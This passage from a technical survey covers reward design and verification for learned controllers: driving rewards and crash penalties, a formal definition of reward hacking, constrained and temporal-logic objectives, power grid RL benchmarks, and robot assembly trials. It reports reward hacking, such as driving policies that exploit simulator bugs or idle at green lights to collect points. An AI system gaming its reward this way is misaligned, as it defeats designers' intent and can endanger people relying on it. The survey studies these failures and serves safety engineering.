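The invented reward above resembles one in the sample, which gives 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for either a crash or running out of time. Apart from some smaller terms, a car that never sets off scores the same as one that crashes. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point and the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002. A crash also ends the drive, so the main deterrent is losing the points available on the rest of the route.

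For the two rewards that did rank staying parked above crashing, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Even under the stricter reward, the car could crash 2,000 times as often per kilometre as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

The other, for crossing intersections, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Waiting out the 20-second time limit loses 1 point, so without discounting, crossing has a higher expected score than waiting if the probability of a crash is below about 18%. Where the car's view is blocked, the limit is 60 seconds and waiting it out loses 3 points. This doubles the acceptable risk to about 36%, even though a blocked view calls for more caution.

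Defenders of small crash penalties argue that large ones make the car learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. They also suggest expressing every reward term in money, which makes the weights easier to justify. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips.

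The audit assessed rewards, not the policies trained on them, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by real road safety. The audited papers date from 2020 or earlier, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that rewards are still commonly built by adding up terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many terms from studies in CARLA, including penalties for near misses and for jittery steering. The choice of terms affects the network's attention as well as the score. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), the same network's attention to the planned route was twice as high under one reward as under another.

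### When a higher score means worse behavior

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that it would become more common as learning systems and their environments grew more complex. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes errors in the reward from errors in the environment, such as a simulator bug that the policy exploits; correcting the reward would not fix the bug.

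Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the training reward with a "true" reward that captures what people want. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's average total under the training reward and J₂ its average total under the true one. Switching from π to π′ then improves the training score and makes the behavior worse.

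Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of rewards is hackable if policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same score.

In the driving example, suppose the correct penalty for a crash is 10,000 points, but training uses 50. A car that used to stay parked starts driving and completes ten extra trips, worth 100 points each, for each extra crash. Per crash, the training score rises by 950 points and the true score falls by 9,000. The two scores conflict whenever the car completes between half a trip and 100 trips per crash. Moving the training penalty closer to 10,000 narrows this range, but only the exact value eliminates it. The theorem extends this reasoning to all rewards of the standard kind, because a policy's average total reward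 is always a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

The theorem also covers policies with nearly the best training score, so looking only at those doesn't avoid the problem, but restricting the policies to a finite set can. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 per room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns a reward of 2 but is worth only 2.5, while cleaning just the kitchen earns 1 and is worth 3.

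This definition is strict because a single pair of misranked policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the newly trained one and a reference, which allows it to prove that its repaired reward is unhackable.

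### A driving reward with fewer terms

If every added term brings more trade-offs, designers can try using fewer. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a driving policy on the reward

rₜ = RCₜ × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route the car completes in step t. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a minor rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 while the car breaks it. A major infraction ends the drive, and T subtracts 1 more point for a collision or a red-light violation.

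Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, an older driving system, which adds up terms for speed, position and heading. Because the correct speed at a red light is zero, Roach's reward kept giving points to a stationary car, and some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red. The new reward offers 100 points in total, all for progress, so waiting earns nothing.

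In CARLA, the new policy scored 64 on a measure that combines progress and infractions, against 22 for Roach and 73 for a planner with hand-written rules. It also hit other vehicles less often than Roach (0.36 against 2.42 on the benchmark's measure). The reward was only part of the reason, because the new policy also trained on 30 times as much data. Under the same training settings, training with the old reward gave a score of 34, against 21 with the new one, when batches of data were small, but 2 against 38 when they were larger.

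However, the new reward fails the same test as most rewards in the audit when judged as a statement of what the car must do. A car that crashes halfway earns 49 points, while one that stays parked earns 0. A car that crashes just before its destination loses little more than 1 point. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that a perfect drive gets the highest possible score, but this doesn't determine how the reward ranks imperfect drives. Knox and colleagues had already noticed that rewarding progress also gives the same score to a car that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and never starts the others.

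The simpler reward is still easier to audit, since one line of arithmetic is enough to find these flaws. It also shows that a reward can train a comparatively safe policy without expressing the safety requirement.

### Limits instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the sum. The designer defines a separate cost and sets a limit d on its average:

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

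E stands for the average over all possible runs. Many algorithms still add a weighted cost to the reward, but they adjust the weight automatically, raising it while the average cost exceeds the limit. The designer only has to choose the limit, which can be in physical units such as newtons.

But a limit on an average allows rare, severe violations. Suppose the assembly robot's peak force must average no more than 50 newtons. If it inserts 99 pegs at 40 newtons and one at 1,000, the average is 49.6 and the policy complies. If each insertion independently has a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 newtons, a test of 100 insertions has a 37% chance of including none that do.

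The designer could instead assign a penalty of 1 whenever the force exceeds 50 newtons during an insertion, and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is then the probability of a violation, so a limit of 0.001 allows an average of one violation per thousand insertions. But this penalty treats 51 newtons the same as 1,000. Another option is to limit the average peak force over the worst 1% of insertions, which would count 1,000 newtons as worse than 51 but takes many more trials to estimate. Setting the permitted probability of a violation to zero would restore the original requirement, but trials alone cannot show that the controller meets it.

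*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks driving objectives instead of adding them up, since a sum loses their order of importance. But if the ranking is strict, safety comes first, and no trip is perfectly safe, the best policy is to stay parked. The designer therefore has to permit some risk and justify how much.

### Requirements in temporal logic

Designers can also state the requirement itself in temporal logic. The most common version, linear temporal logic, adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The gearbox's ban on two shifts in a row becomes

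G(shift → X stay)

which means that whenever the controller shifts, it must stay in gear at the next step. A program can translate this formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows a run and remembers only what the formula needs:

| Automaton state | After "stay" | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready | Just shifted |
| Just shifted | Ready | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

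The verifier then builds the product of the automaton and the system, in which each state pairs a gearbox state with an automaton state. The gearbox has 1,705 states and the automaton has two besides "violated", so the product has 3,410 states without a violation, plus one for all violations. Storing the last action in full took 5,115 states, because it also separated upshifts from downshifts. The verifier only has to check that no run reaches "violated".

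Other formulas need far more memory. Suppose each press of a button must cause a shift exactly ten steps later. The automaton has to record which of the last ten steps had a press, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and a product of about 1.7 million states. With a delay of 20 steps, the product has about 1.8 billion states. Combining separate requirements can also multiply the number of states. Marzari and colleagues warn about this exponential growth.

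Stating the requirement as a formula doesn't remove the need for a reward either, because the learning algorithm still needs numbers to maximize. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes choosing a reward that leads to the best policy for a formula as a "crucial obstacle". Its solution is to attach rewards to the product and discount them in a special way.

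### Which requirements can be learned with guarantees

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of trial steps only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle. "No collision in the next 1,000 steps" is such a formula, but "never collide" and "eventually arrive" are not. "Nearly optimal" means that the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, and the guarantee must hold with confidence 1 − δ in every environment. Alur and colleagues had independently proved a weaker version of this result.

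The proof uses an environment like the following. A machine has two buttons. Each press of the bad button breaks it with probability p, and each press of the good one makes it permanently safe with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Always pressing the good button guarantees that the machine never breaks, while always pressing the bad one eventually breaks it. Until something happens, the algorithm can only guess which is which. It therefore needs at least

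N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

trial steps. For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 steps if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Nobody knows p in advance, so no fixed number of steps is always enough.

A time limit removes the difficulty. If p is one in a million and the machine only has to last 1,000 steps, even the bad button has just a 0.1% chance of breaking it in that time, so a wrong guess hardly matters. A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability.

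In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm for designers who don't know the environment's smallest transition probability. The algorithm guesses 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and learns a new policy in each round. If the true value is one in a million, the guess is low enough from round 20. They proved that, with probability 1, every policy after some later round is optimal. But a user who doesn't know the environment's probabilities can't tell when that round has come, so the theorem gives no confidence that any particular policy is optimal.

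These guarantees also concern learning the best possible policy, which may not be safe. If the best policy avoids collisions in 90% of runs, an algorithm that learns it perfectly will still collide in the other 10%. However, the impossibility result applies to learning, so it doesn't rule out proving that a finished policy is safe in a known model.

### Checking a reward before training

In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues wrote the reward for a simulated racing car as six automata with 21 states in total, covering goals such as staying in the middle of the track and avoiding damage. Before training, they used UPPAAL, a program that explores every state of such a model, to check the reward against properties the designers wanted. For example, a car on a straight that is more than 10 km/h below its target speed should get a negative reward for speed. They report that these checks helped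 them fix mistakes.

Alone on the track, the car trained on the checked reward was in the center 83.6% of the time, against 60.9% for the car trained on a single-formula reward. With opponents, it was again in the center more often, but it was also stuck more often, at 37.2% against 29.7%. A reward can pass every check and still produce a policy that drives poorly, because the checks cover the reward at each moment, while the policy's behavior depends on the total over a whole run.

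The properties can also be wrong. One of the two published examples is meant to show that a car in the center of the road, undamaged and near its target speed, gets a positive reward overall. As printed, it applies only when the speed error is below 10 km/h and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed. If both conditions measure the same gap, no state can meet them, and the property holds whatever the reward is. This may be a misprint, but UPPAAL would have accepted the property as written.

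In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsch proposes deriving the reward from the specification. A formal model of safe control yields formulas that can check each action, and some of these become reward terms. After training, a verifier checks the network against the same formulas. A policy trained this way should need fewer corrections from a safety layer while it operates.

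### Whether a separate specification is enough

These problems arguably do not matter once there is a separate specification, because a proof that the policy meets the specification holds regardless of the reward used in training. If the reward omits a hazard that the specification includes, the verifier can detect the resulting violation.

This protection fails if the specification leaves out the same hazard as the reward. Suppose a car's reward and specification both cover collisions with cyclists, but not how closely the car may pass them. The reward includes points for speed, so the car learns to pass at 20 centimetres without slowing down. A proof that the car never hits a cyclist succeeds, even though the car is dangerous to cycle next to.

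How often a hazard is missing from both documents depends on who writes them. If there are 50 hazards and each document leaves out five at random, an average of only 0.5 hazards will be missing from both. If one team writes both documents from the same list, and that list omits five hazards, all five will be missing from both. Mitsch's method has this weakness because the reward terms and the final check come from the same model.

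A specification also has to require more than safety, because a car could avoid collisions by staying parked. Landers and Doryab distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens, and a driving specification needs both. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline, such as arriving within 30 minutes, makes it possible to check the requirement in a finite test.

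The reward can still help a verifier find omissions in the specification, because it shows which behavior training encouraged. For each reward term, the verifier can ask what harmful behavior might earn a car more points, and whether the specification forbids that behavior. In the cycling example, asking this about the points for speed could have revealed the missing rule on passing distance.

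## Power grid controllers in simulation

Grid controllers are easier to model than cars with cameras. Their observations are numbers such as line loads and generator output, and engineers know the equations for how power flows. They are still hard to verify because they have so many possible actions and must meet a safety rule about failures that have not happened yet.

### Keeping lines within their limits

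A power line heats up as it carries more current, so each line has a current limit. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, operators cannot direct power from a particular generator to a particular customer. Power spreads over all the lines according to physical laws. If one line disconnects, its power moves to the others and may overload them, which can end in a blackout.

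Operators can relieve an overloaded line by redispatch, which means changing how much the generators produce. This is expensive because operators have to compensate the producers. They can also change the grid's topology, the way its lines, generators and loads connect to each other. This costs almost nothing because it takes only a few remote switching commands, but there are far too many possible changes to try them all.

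In 2019 the French grid operator RTE started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs operate a simulated grid. RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. A line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps disconnects automatically. The run ends if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated.

### Counting substation configurations

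Each simulated substation has two metal bars, called busbars, and every line, generator and load at the substation connects to one of them. Using both busbars splits the substation into two separate nodes, so power has to take different routes.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark built on Grid2Op, give the example of a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. Seven connections with two choices each make 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Swapping the two bars changes nothing electrically, which leaves 64. In eight of these, all four lines are on the same bar, so the other bar is either empty or holds equipment that is cut off from the grid. The benchmark's formula subtracts these eight, and one more for the configuration already in place:

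2^(4+2+1−1) − 2^(2+1) − 1 = 64 − 8 − 1 = 55

If everything starts on one bar, the eight configurations already include that one, so a direct count gives 56 actions. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a follow-up by Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), counts 63 for the same substation because it subtracts only the existing configuration. Seven of those would isolate a generator or a load and end the run.

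Each additional connection at a substation doubles the number of possible configurations. A substation with 17 connections has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 configurations before exclusions, and the larger grids in RL2Grid have substations with over 65,000 configurations. Rearranging two such substations together gives more than four billion combinations. By default, Grid2Op lets a controller change only one substation per step, so the controller has to make larger rearrangements in sequence. Every intermediate configuration has to be safe too.

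### The RL2Grid benchmark

RL2Grid has 39 tasks on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 tasks the controller changes the topology, and in the other seven it adjusts generators and batteries. A run lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days. All the grids have planned maintenance, and some also have unplanned outages, in which the simulator disconnects a line without warning.

The reward at each step is a weighted sum of three terms:

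R = α · survival + β · overload + η · cost

The survival term gives the controller a constant reward for every step the grid stays in operation. The overload term rises with the spare capacity on the lines and falls when lines are overloaded or disconnected. The cost term penalizes redispatch and energy lost in transmission. Marchesini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each term, and chose 0.1 for survival and 0.3 for each of the other two in the topology tasks.

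They also chose a discount factor of 0.9. For a policy that acts at every step, this gives an effective horizon of about ten steps, or 50 minutes, by Murphy's rule of thumb. The task lasts four weeks, and a blackout two hours away has a weight of only 8% in the discounted sum of rewards.

The table shows survival rates for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The survival rate is the average share of the 28 days for which the grid stayed in operation. PPO ran alone and with two rules based on what human operators do. With the idle rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. With the recovery rule, it returns the grid to its original topology during these periods.

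| Grid | Unplanned outages | Actions available | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 50 of 209 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 50 of 66,978 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 50 of 72,461 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations | Yes | 50 of 73,328 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Two other algorithms, DQN and SAC, scored at most 0.27 on the largest grid with unplanned outages. Controllers that adjusted generators instead of the topology reached at most 0.25 there. Every training run had a limit of 48 hours, so longer training might improve these scores.

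### What a survival rate shows

A survival rate of 0.28 means the grid lasted just under eight of the 28 days on average. That is not good enough, but a high rate is harder to interpret. At 0.99, the average run loses 6.7 hours. This could mean that one run in a hundred fails at the very start, or that every run fails during the last day. If failures happen halfway through on average, 2% of runs end in a blackout, or about one every four years of operation.

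The average therefore doesn't determine the probability of failure, which a safety requirement would limit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one month in a thousand ends in a blackout, a tester would need about 3,000 simulated months without one, or 230 years of operation, and the result would hold only for the simulator.

Survival rates are more useful for comparing controllers if the comparison includes one that does nothing. In MARL2Grid-TR, a controller that does nothing on the 14-substation grid has a survival rate of 0.18. QPLEX, a learning algorithm, scored 0.04, so its decisions led to earlier blackouts than doing nothing.

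The score also leaves out everything short of a blackout. Two controllers can both keep the grid running for the month even if one repeatedly overloads lines for five minutes at a time, which wears out equipment and leaves little margin for error.

### Training with safety limits

Marchesini and colleagues also tested two versions of constrained reinforcement learning on the 14-substation grid, using a constrained form of PPO. One limits unmet demand and isolated parts of the grid. The other keeps a count over the whole run of overloaded lines and lines that disconnect because of an overload.

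The constrained controllers overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones, and they also failed to keep the grid running for long. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constraints made it harder to learn to operate the grid at all.

It is also unclear which limits applied. The main text sets the limit on unmet demand and isolation to zero, but the list of settings gives zero for overloads and 50 for unmet demand and isolation. No run could exceed a limit of 50 on unmet demand and isolation, because the first such event ends the run. MARL2Grid-TR lists the two values the other way round, so they may have been swapped by mistake.

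In MARL2Grid-TR, the constrained controllers stayed closer to their limits but still kept the grid running for at most about a fifth of the run, about as long as doing nothing did. Low violation totals are weak evidence of safety here, because counting stops at a blackout, and a controller that loses the grid on the first day has little time to accumulate overloads.

### What a shortened action list leaves out

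The results in the table come from the easiest level of RL2Grid, where the policy chooses among 50 actions. To pick them, Marchesini and colleagues simulated actions for 72 hours on a computer cluster, ranked them by how long each one kept the grid running under normal conditions, and took the top 50. On the largest grid, these are less than 0.1% of the full list of actions. Harder levels offer around 300, 1,900 and 11,800 actions. RL2Grid has no results with the full list for the 36- and 118-substation grids, partly because the algorithms already did poorly with shorter lists.

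Contestants in Learning to Run a Power Network also shortened their lists of actions. Van der Sar and colleagues describe one team that had a simple program try every action on the 36-substation grid, then kept only the 208 actions, out of about 65,000, that the program ever used. The team that won the 2022 contest had come third the year before, when it kept the full list to avoid losing useful actions. It won after reducing the list to 2,000.

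Restricting the policy to a list of 50 actions makes some proofs easier. Proving that the policy never picks a particular forbidden action takes 49 comparisons instead of 73,327, and the proof is valid because the policy can't choose anything outside the list. But the proof doesn't show that the list always contains a safe action. If all 50 actions lead to an overload in some state, every policy restricted to them will fail in that state. A low survival rate could therefore mean that the policy chose badly or that the list lacked the right action.

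Ranking actions by average performance tends to remove those that matter only in rare emergencies, and ranking them individually can also remove those that work only in combination. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, found a case of the second problem in data from a European grid operator. No single substation split or line disconnection solved the overload, but two splits together cut the total, measured at each line's worst outage, from 1,269 to 163 megawatts.

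Most contest programs also simulate several actions before choosing one. According to van der Sar and colleagues, only one of the solutions they describe, a joint winner in 2019, relied on its network alone. For the others, a proof about the network's top-rated action would not cover the controller's behavior, because the controller may choose a different action after simulation. Verification would also have to cover the search and any hand-written rules.

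Controllers can also do well without learning. In the 2022 competition, the second-place program searched 314 actions by brute force. Its team had also tried reinforcement learning, but got no better results. The third-place program did no learning either, and chose from 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions combined with redispatch.

### Newer learning methods

Several newer methods divide the problem into smaller parts. In MARL2Grid-TR, each policy controls one region of the grid. The 14-substation grid has three regions, with 61, 55 and 89 actions. Each policy has few actions to choose from, but together the three can choose 61 × 55 × 89 = 298,595 combinations, and an action that relieves a line in one region may overload a line in another.

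The best algorithm, MAPPO, reached a survival rate of 0.79 on two years of test data for this grid, compared with 0.38 for a single PPO policy that observed everything. On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO's survival rate was close to zero. The idle rule had helped a lot in RL2Grid, but here it lowered the survival rate on the smallest grid to about 0.2. Marchesini and colleagues think it gave the policies too few opportunities to learn to coordinate.

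Adjusting generators and batteries went much better, although these actions are continuous. On the 118-substation grid, PPO survived for 67% of a week on average, compared with 29% for doing nothing. Its reward was 1 minus the average line load, which is simple but does not express the requirement. If 185 lines are at 30% of their limits and one is at 150%, the reward is 0.69. If all 186 lines are at 40%, the reward is 0.60, even though no line is overloaded.

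The published reward formula for the topology tasks may contain an error. It adds points for an overloaded line, but the text describes this term as a penalty. The successful policies kept plenty of spare capacity on their lines, so the mistake is probably in the paper, not in the code.

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) makes the shortened list of actions depend on the situation. When a line gets close to its limit, one neural network predicts the highest line load that would follow each action. The method keeps the actions with the lowest predicted loads (512 on the larger grids). A second network then chooses among these actions, using scores adjusted by the predictions. The table shows how many of the 2,017 steps (one week) each controller lasted.

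| Controller | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,679 | 1,391 | 113 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy's method | 2,017 | 1,774 | 435 |
| Agent adapted from the 2023 contest winner | Not tested | Not tested | 718 |

The contest agent was built for the largest grid and could take several actions at once. The new method took only one at a time but chose actions 2.5 times as fast. Both kept the grid running for less than half the week.

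The perfect score on the smallest grid comes from only five test weeks. A controller that fails in 45% of weeks would still pass five in a row 5% of the time, so five weeks are too few to reveal rare failures. The method also relies on its predictions of line loads, and no theorem limits how wrong they can be. If the first network underestimates a danger, it can put unsafe actions on the list and leave safe ones out. A proof would therefore have to cover both networks.

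In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report that pure reinforcement learning is "not sufficient" for a reliable system. They tested controllers that search ahead as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The best combination had a few hand-written rules, a reward with only two values, and observations of line loads only. On a grid with 186 lines, each observation would contain 186 numbers, compared with the 4,460 that describe the full state in MARL2Grid-TR. A smaller observation can make the neural network easier to verify, but it also omits facts that affect safety, such as which substations the controller must wait to switch again.

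### Surviving the loss of any one component

Real grids have to meet a stricter requirement than the simulated ones. They must keep working if any single component fails, such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule because a grid with N components has to work with any N − 1 of them.

Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 120 megawatts into a city. Each is at 60% of its limit, so a controller with the idle rule does nothing. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 120 megawatts and is overloaded. A rule requiring the grid to withstand the loss of any one line would limit the two to 100 megawatts in total. In the simulation, the riskier state lowers the controller's survival rate only if one of the lines fails.

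A grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single-line outages and 186 × 185 / 2 = 17,205 possible double outages. Double outages matter because operators must keep the grid secure at all times, which includes preparing for a second failure after the first. Checking every step of a 28-day run takes about 1.5 million calculations for single outages and 139 million for double outages. To compare all 73,328 actions at one step, a controller would need 13.6 million calculations for single outages alone.

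These are also only the states that occur in one run. Demand and wind power vary continuously, so a proof would have to cover whole ranges of values, as the proofs for neural networks that predict power flow do.

RL2Grid's unplanned outages are random, so they can't replace the N-1 check. Even if every line were equally likely to fail, there would be a 58% chance that 100 outages missed any given line. Marchesini and colleagues say that future benchmarks should test all single failures, or use an opponent designed to find each controller's weaknesses. They still list an explicit N-1 check as future work in their 2026 benchmark. At a conference in September, Jendrian (2026) presented controllers with the check built into their training. These controllers propose switching actions after a line has failed, and a person sees the results on a map.

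Grid security calculations can take too long even without a learned controller. LF Energy (2026), which hosts open-source software for grid operators, reports that Europe's coordinated intraday security analysis took longer than the required time resolution.

### What grid operators use

The tools closest to everyday use advise people instead of controlling the grid, and the best documented ones do not use reinforcement learning. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the system that the Dutch operator TenneT uses to plan the next day for nine substations. The system uses a fast approximation to calculate line loads for all relevant topologies, selects 20 to 30 plans for the day, and runs a full outage analysis on each before the operator chooses. Simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

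Operators have to understand a plan thoroughly before they can use it, so TenneT did not want to give them unfamiliar plans every day. The first version of GridOptions therefore used a fixed list of plans, which the developers would update about once a month after evaluating new ones with the operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls GridOptions one of the first AI-based tools in a control room and notes that people keep full control.

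Planners at two European operators are testing a more ambitious program by Westerbeck and colleagues. One of the grids has 168,596 substation actions and 318 lines or transformers that operators can disconnect. Choosing up to three actions and two disconnections gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the best results, tried about 768,000 of them in three minutes.

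The search uses a linear approximation of power flow, so a slower, more accurate model checks the most promising candidates against every outage on the list. On the other operator's grid, only 16.9% of these candidates passed. About a quarter failed because the accurate model showed more overload or more overloaded lines than before the change, although the approximation had predicted an improvement. For many others, the accurate model's calculation found no solution, which may indicate a voltage collapse. A controller that relied on the approximation alone would often have made the grid's condition worse.

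Candidates that pass go to the operators, who make the final assessment. The program does not check short circuits or whether the grid stays stable in the seconds after a disturbance, so the operators study these themselves if necessary. German operators typically have about 45 minutes for this stage of planning, and the program has to finish within 15 to leave them enough time.

People using these tools approve one action for a specific forecast, after an outage analysis. This is a much smaller task than verifying a policy for every state it might encounter. The need for human approval also limits how many options a tool can offer. According to *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026), operators cannot realistically choose among thousands of configurations in real time. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*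 (2026) states that operators must be able to audit a learned controller's recommendations.

*Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's grid operator, NESO, found partly developed tools in use at 13 grid operators, but only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms. None handled line loads, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. NESO lists fragility to network changes and lower accuracy on unfamiliar data among the weaknesses of machine learning, and says a person is still needed.

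Reinforcement learning is starting to provide suggestions in this work. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, an early-stage project whose contributors include RTE and TenneT, aims to build learned advisers that also report their uncertainty. Grid operators would test them in Grid2Op before using them. Marchesini and colleagues propose further steps before wider use, including safety filters and a "shadow mode" trial, in which the controller runs alongside the real operators but nobody carries out its recommendations.

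The team that won the 2022 contest has also adapted its controller to recommend actions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that produces a ranked list of actions in under three seconds, with an outage analysis for each. A person must confirm an action before it takes effect.

They also tested what happens if the forecast behind a plan is wrong. They made plans for one forecast, then raised or lowered all wind power by 10%, or shifted it by 25% between the east and west of the grid. More than 75% of the topology actions still reduced congestion. A small share made congestion much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads, and such cases were much more common than under the original forecast. An operator who checks a plan against only one forecast could approve such an action.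 Checking it against the original and all four altered forecasts, with the 752 outages listed for Westerbeck and colleagues' larger grid, would take 3,760 calculations for each hour of the plan.

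## Factory robots in physical trials

Unlike the grid controllers, learned robot controllers have completed thousands of runs on real hardware. Worn grippers, shiny parts and friction affect these runs as they would in a factory, so the results do not depend on the quality of a simulator. But every run takes robot time and often a person's time, so most studies test each task only about a hundred times.

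### What the policy receives and controls

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to assemble computers, furniture and car parts. The policy that inserts a memory card into a motherboard receives color images from two cameras on the robot's wrist, each reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, along with the gripper's position, velocity and contact forces. The two images together contain 98,304 numbers. Ten times a second, the policy outputs six numbers, which set how fast the gripper moves along three axes and turns around them. Tasks with two arms use twelve numbers, and some tasks add a choice to open, close or hold each gripper.

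Larger policies called vision-language-action models also take instructions in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that these models compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. The models therefore usually output several future actions at once, called a chunk. If a chunk lasts half a second and a worker's hand moves at 1 m/s, the hand can travel 50 centimetres before the policy accounts for the movement.

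### Why contact is hard to model

Engineers can predict an arm's motion through free space well, but contact complicates the equations. Two parts can be apart, touching without sliding, or sliding at each point where they might touch, and each case has its own equations. A part with four pins has 3⁴ = 81 combinations at any moment, and up to 81¹⁰ (about 10¹⁹) sequences over ten steps. Luo and colleagues point out that planners with explicit contact models quickly become impractical for this reason.

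Small position errors also cause large errors in force. Suppose pressing a part 1 mm further into a surface raises the force by 100 newtons. If the position is known only to within half a millimetre either way, the verifier must allow for a 100-newton range of forces. When a wire has to enter a hole with a fraction of a millimetre to spare, a small range of positions can include some that lead to a clean insertion and others that lead to a jam. Reachability analysis has to follow both outcomes, and a few state variables cannot describe the shape of a bent wire.

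### Assembly learned on the robot

Luo and colleagues avoid the modelling problem by training on the real robot. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. The reward is 1 when a second neural network classifies the camera images as showing a completed task, and 0 otherwise. Some tasks also have a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, and most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training.

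A conventional controller, not the reward, limits force. Running 1,000 times a second, it pulls the gripper towards the policy's target position as a spring and a damper would, and caps the distance to the target that it uses to calculate the force. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 1 centimetre, the spring force is at most 20 newtons, whatever the network outputs. The damping force has a much looser bound, because the target can jump. If the capped distance goes from one limit to the opposite one within a millisecond, a damping of 50 newtons per m/s can add as much as 1,000 newtons for that instant. The cap also doesn't remove the momentum of an arm that is already moving.

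On each of 12 tasks, the trained policy succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. Policies that only imitated people succeeded about half the time on average. By the 3/p rule, after 100 successes in a row the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The robots also assembled a whole shelf in all ten trials, with up to two attempts at each stage, but with so few trials the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Jobs with more stages have more chances to fail. If each of the four stages of the motherboard assembly failed independently 3% of the time, more than one motherboard in ten would have a failed stage.

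The trials covered a narrow range of conditions. The starting position varied by 2 centimetres for one computer part and 8 centimetres for the shelf's side panels, and the settings list no variation for three tasks. The robots recovered when Luo and colleagues moved the motherboard during insertion or forced grippers open, but the researchers present these recoveries as examples, without success rates. They say they did not vary the conditions extensively or test the policies in unstructured environments.

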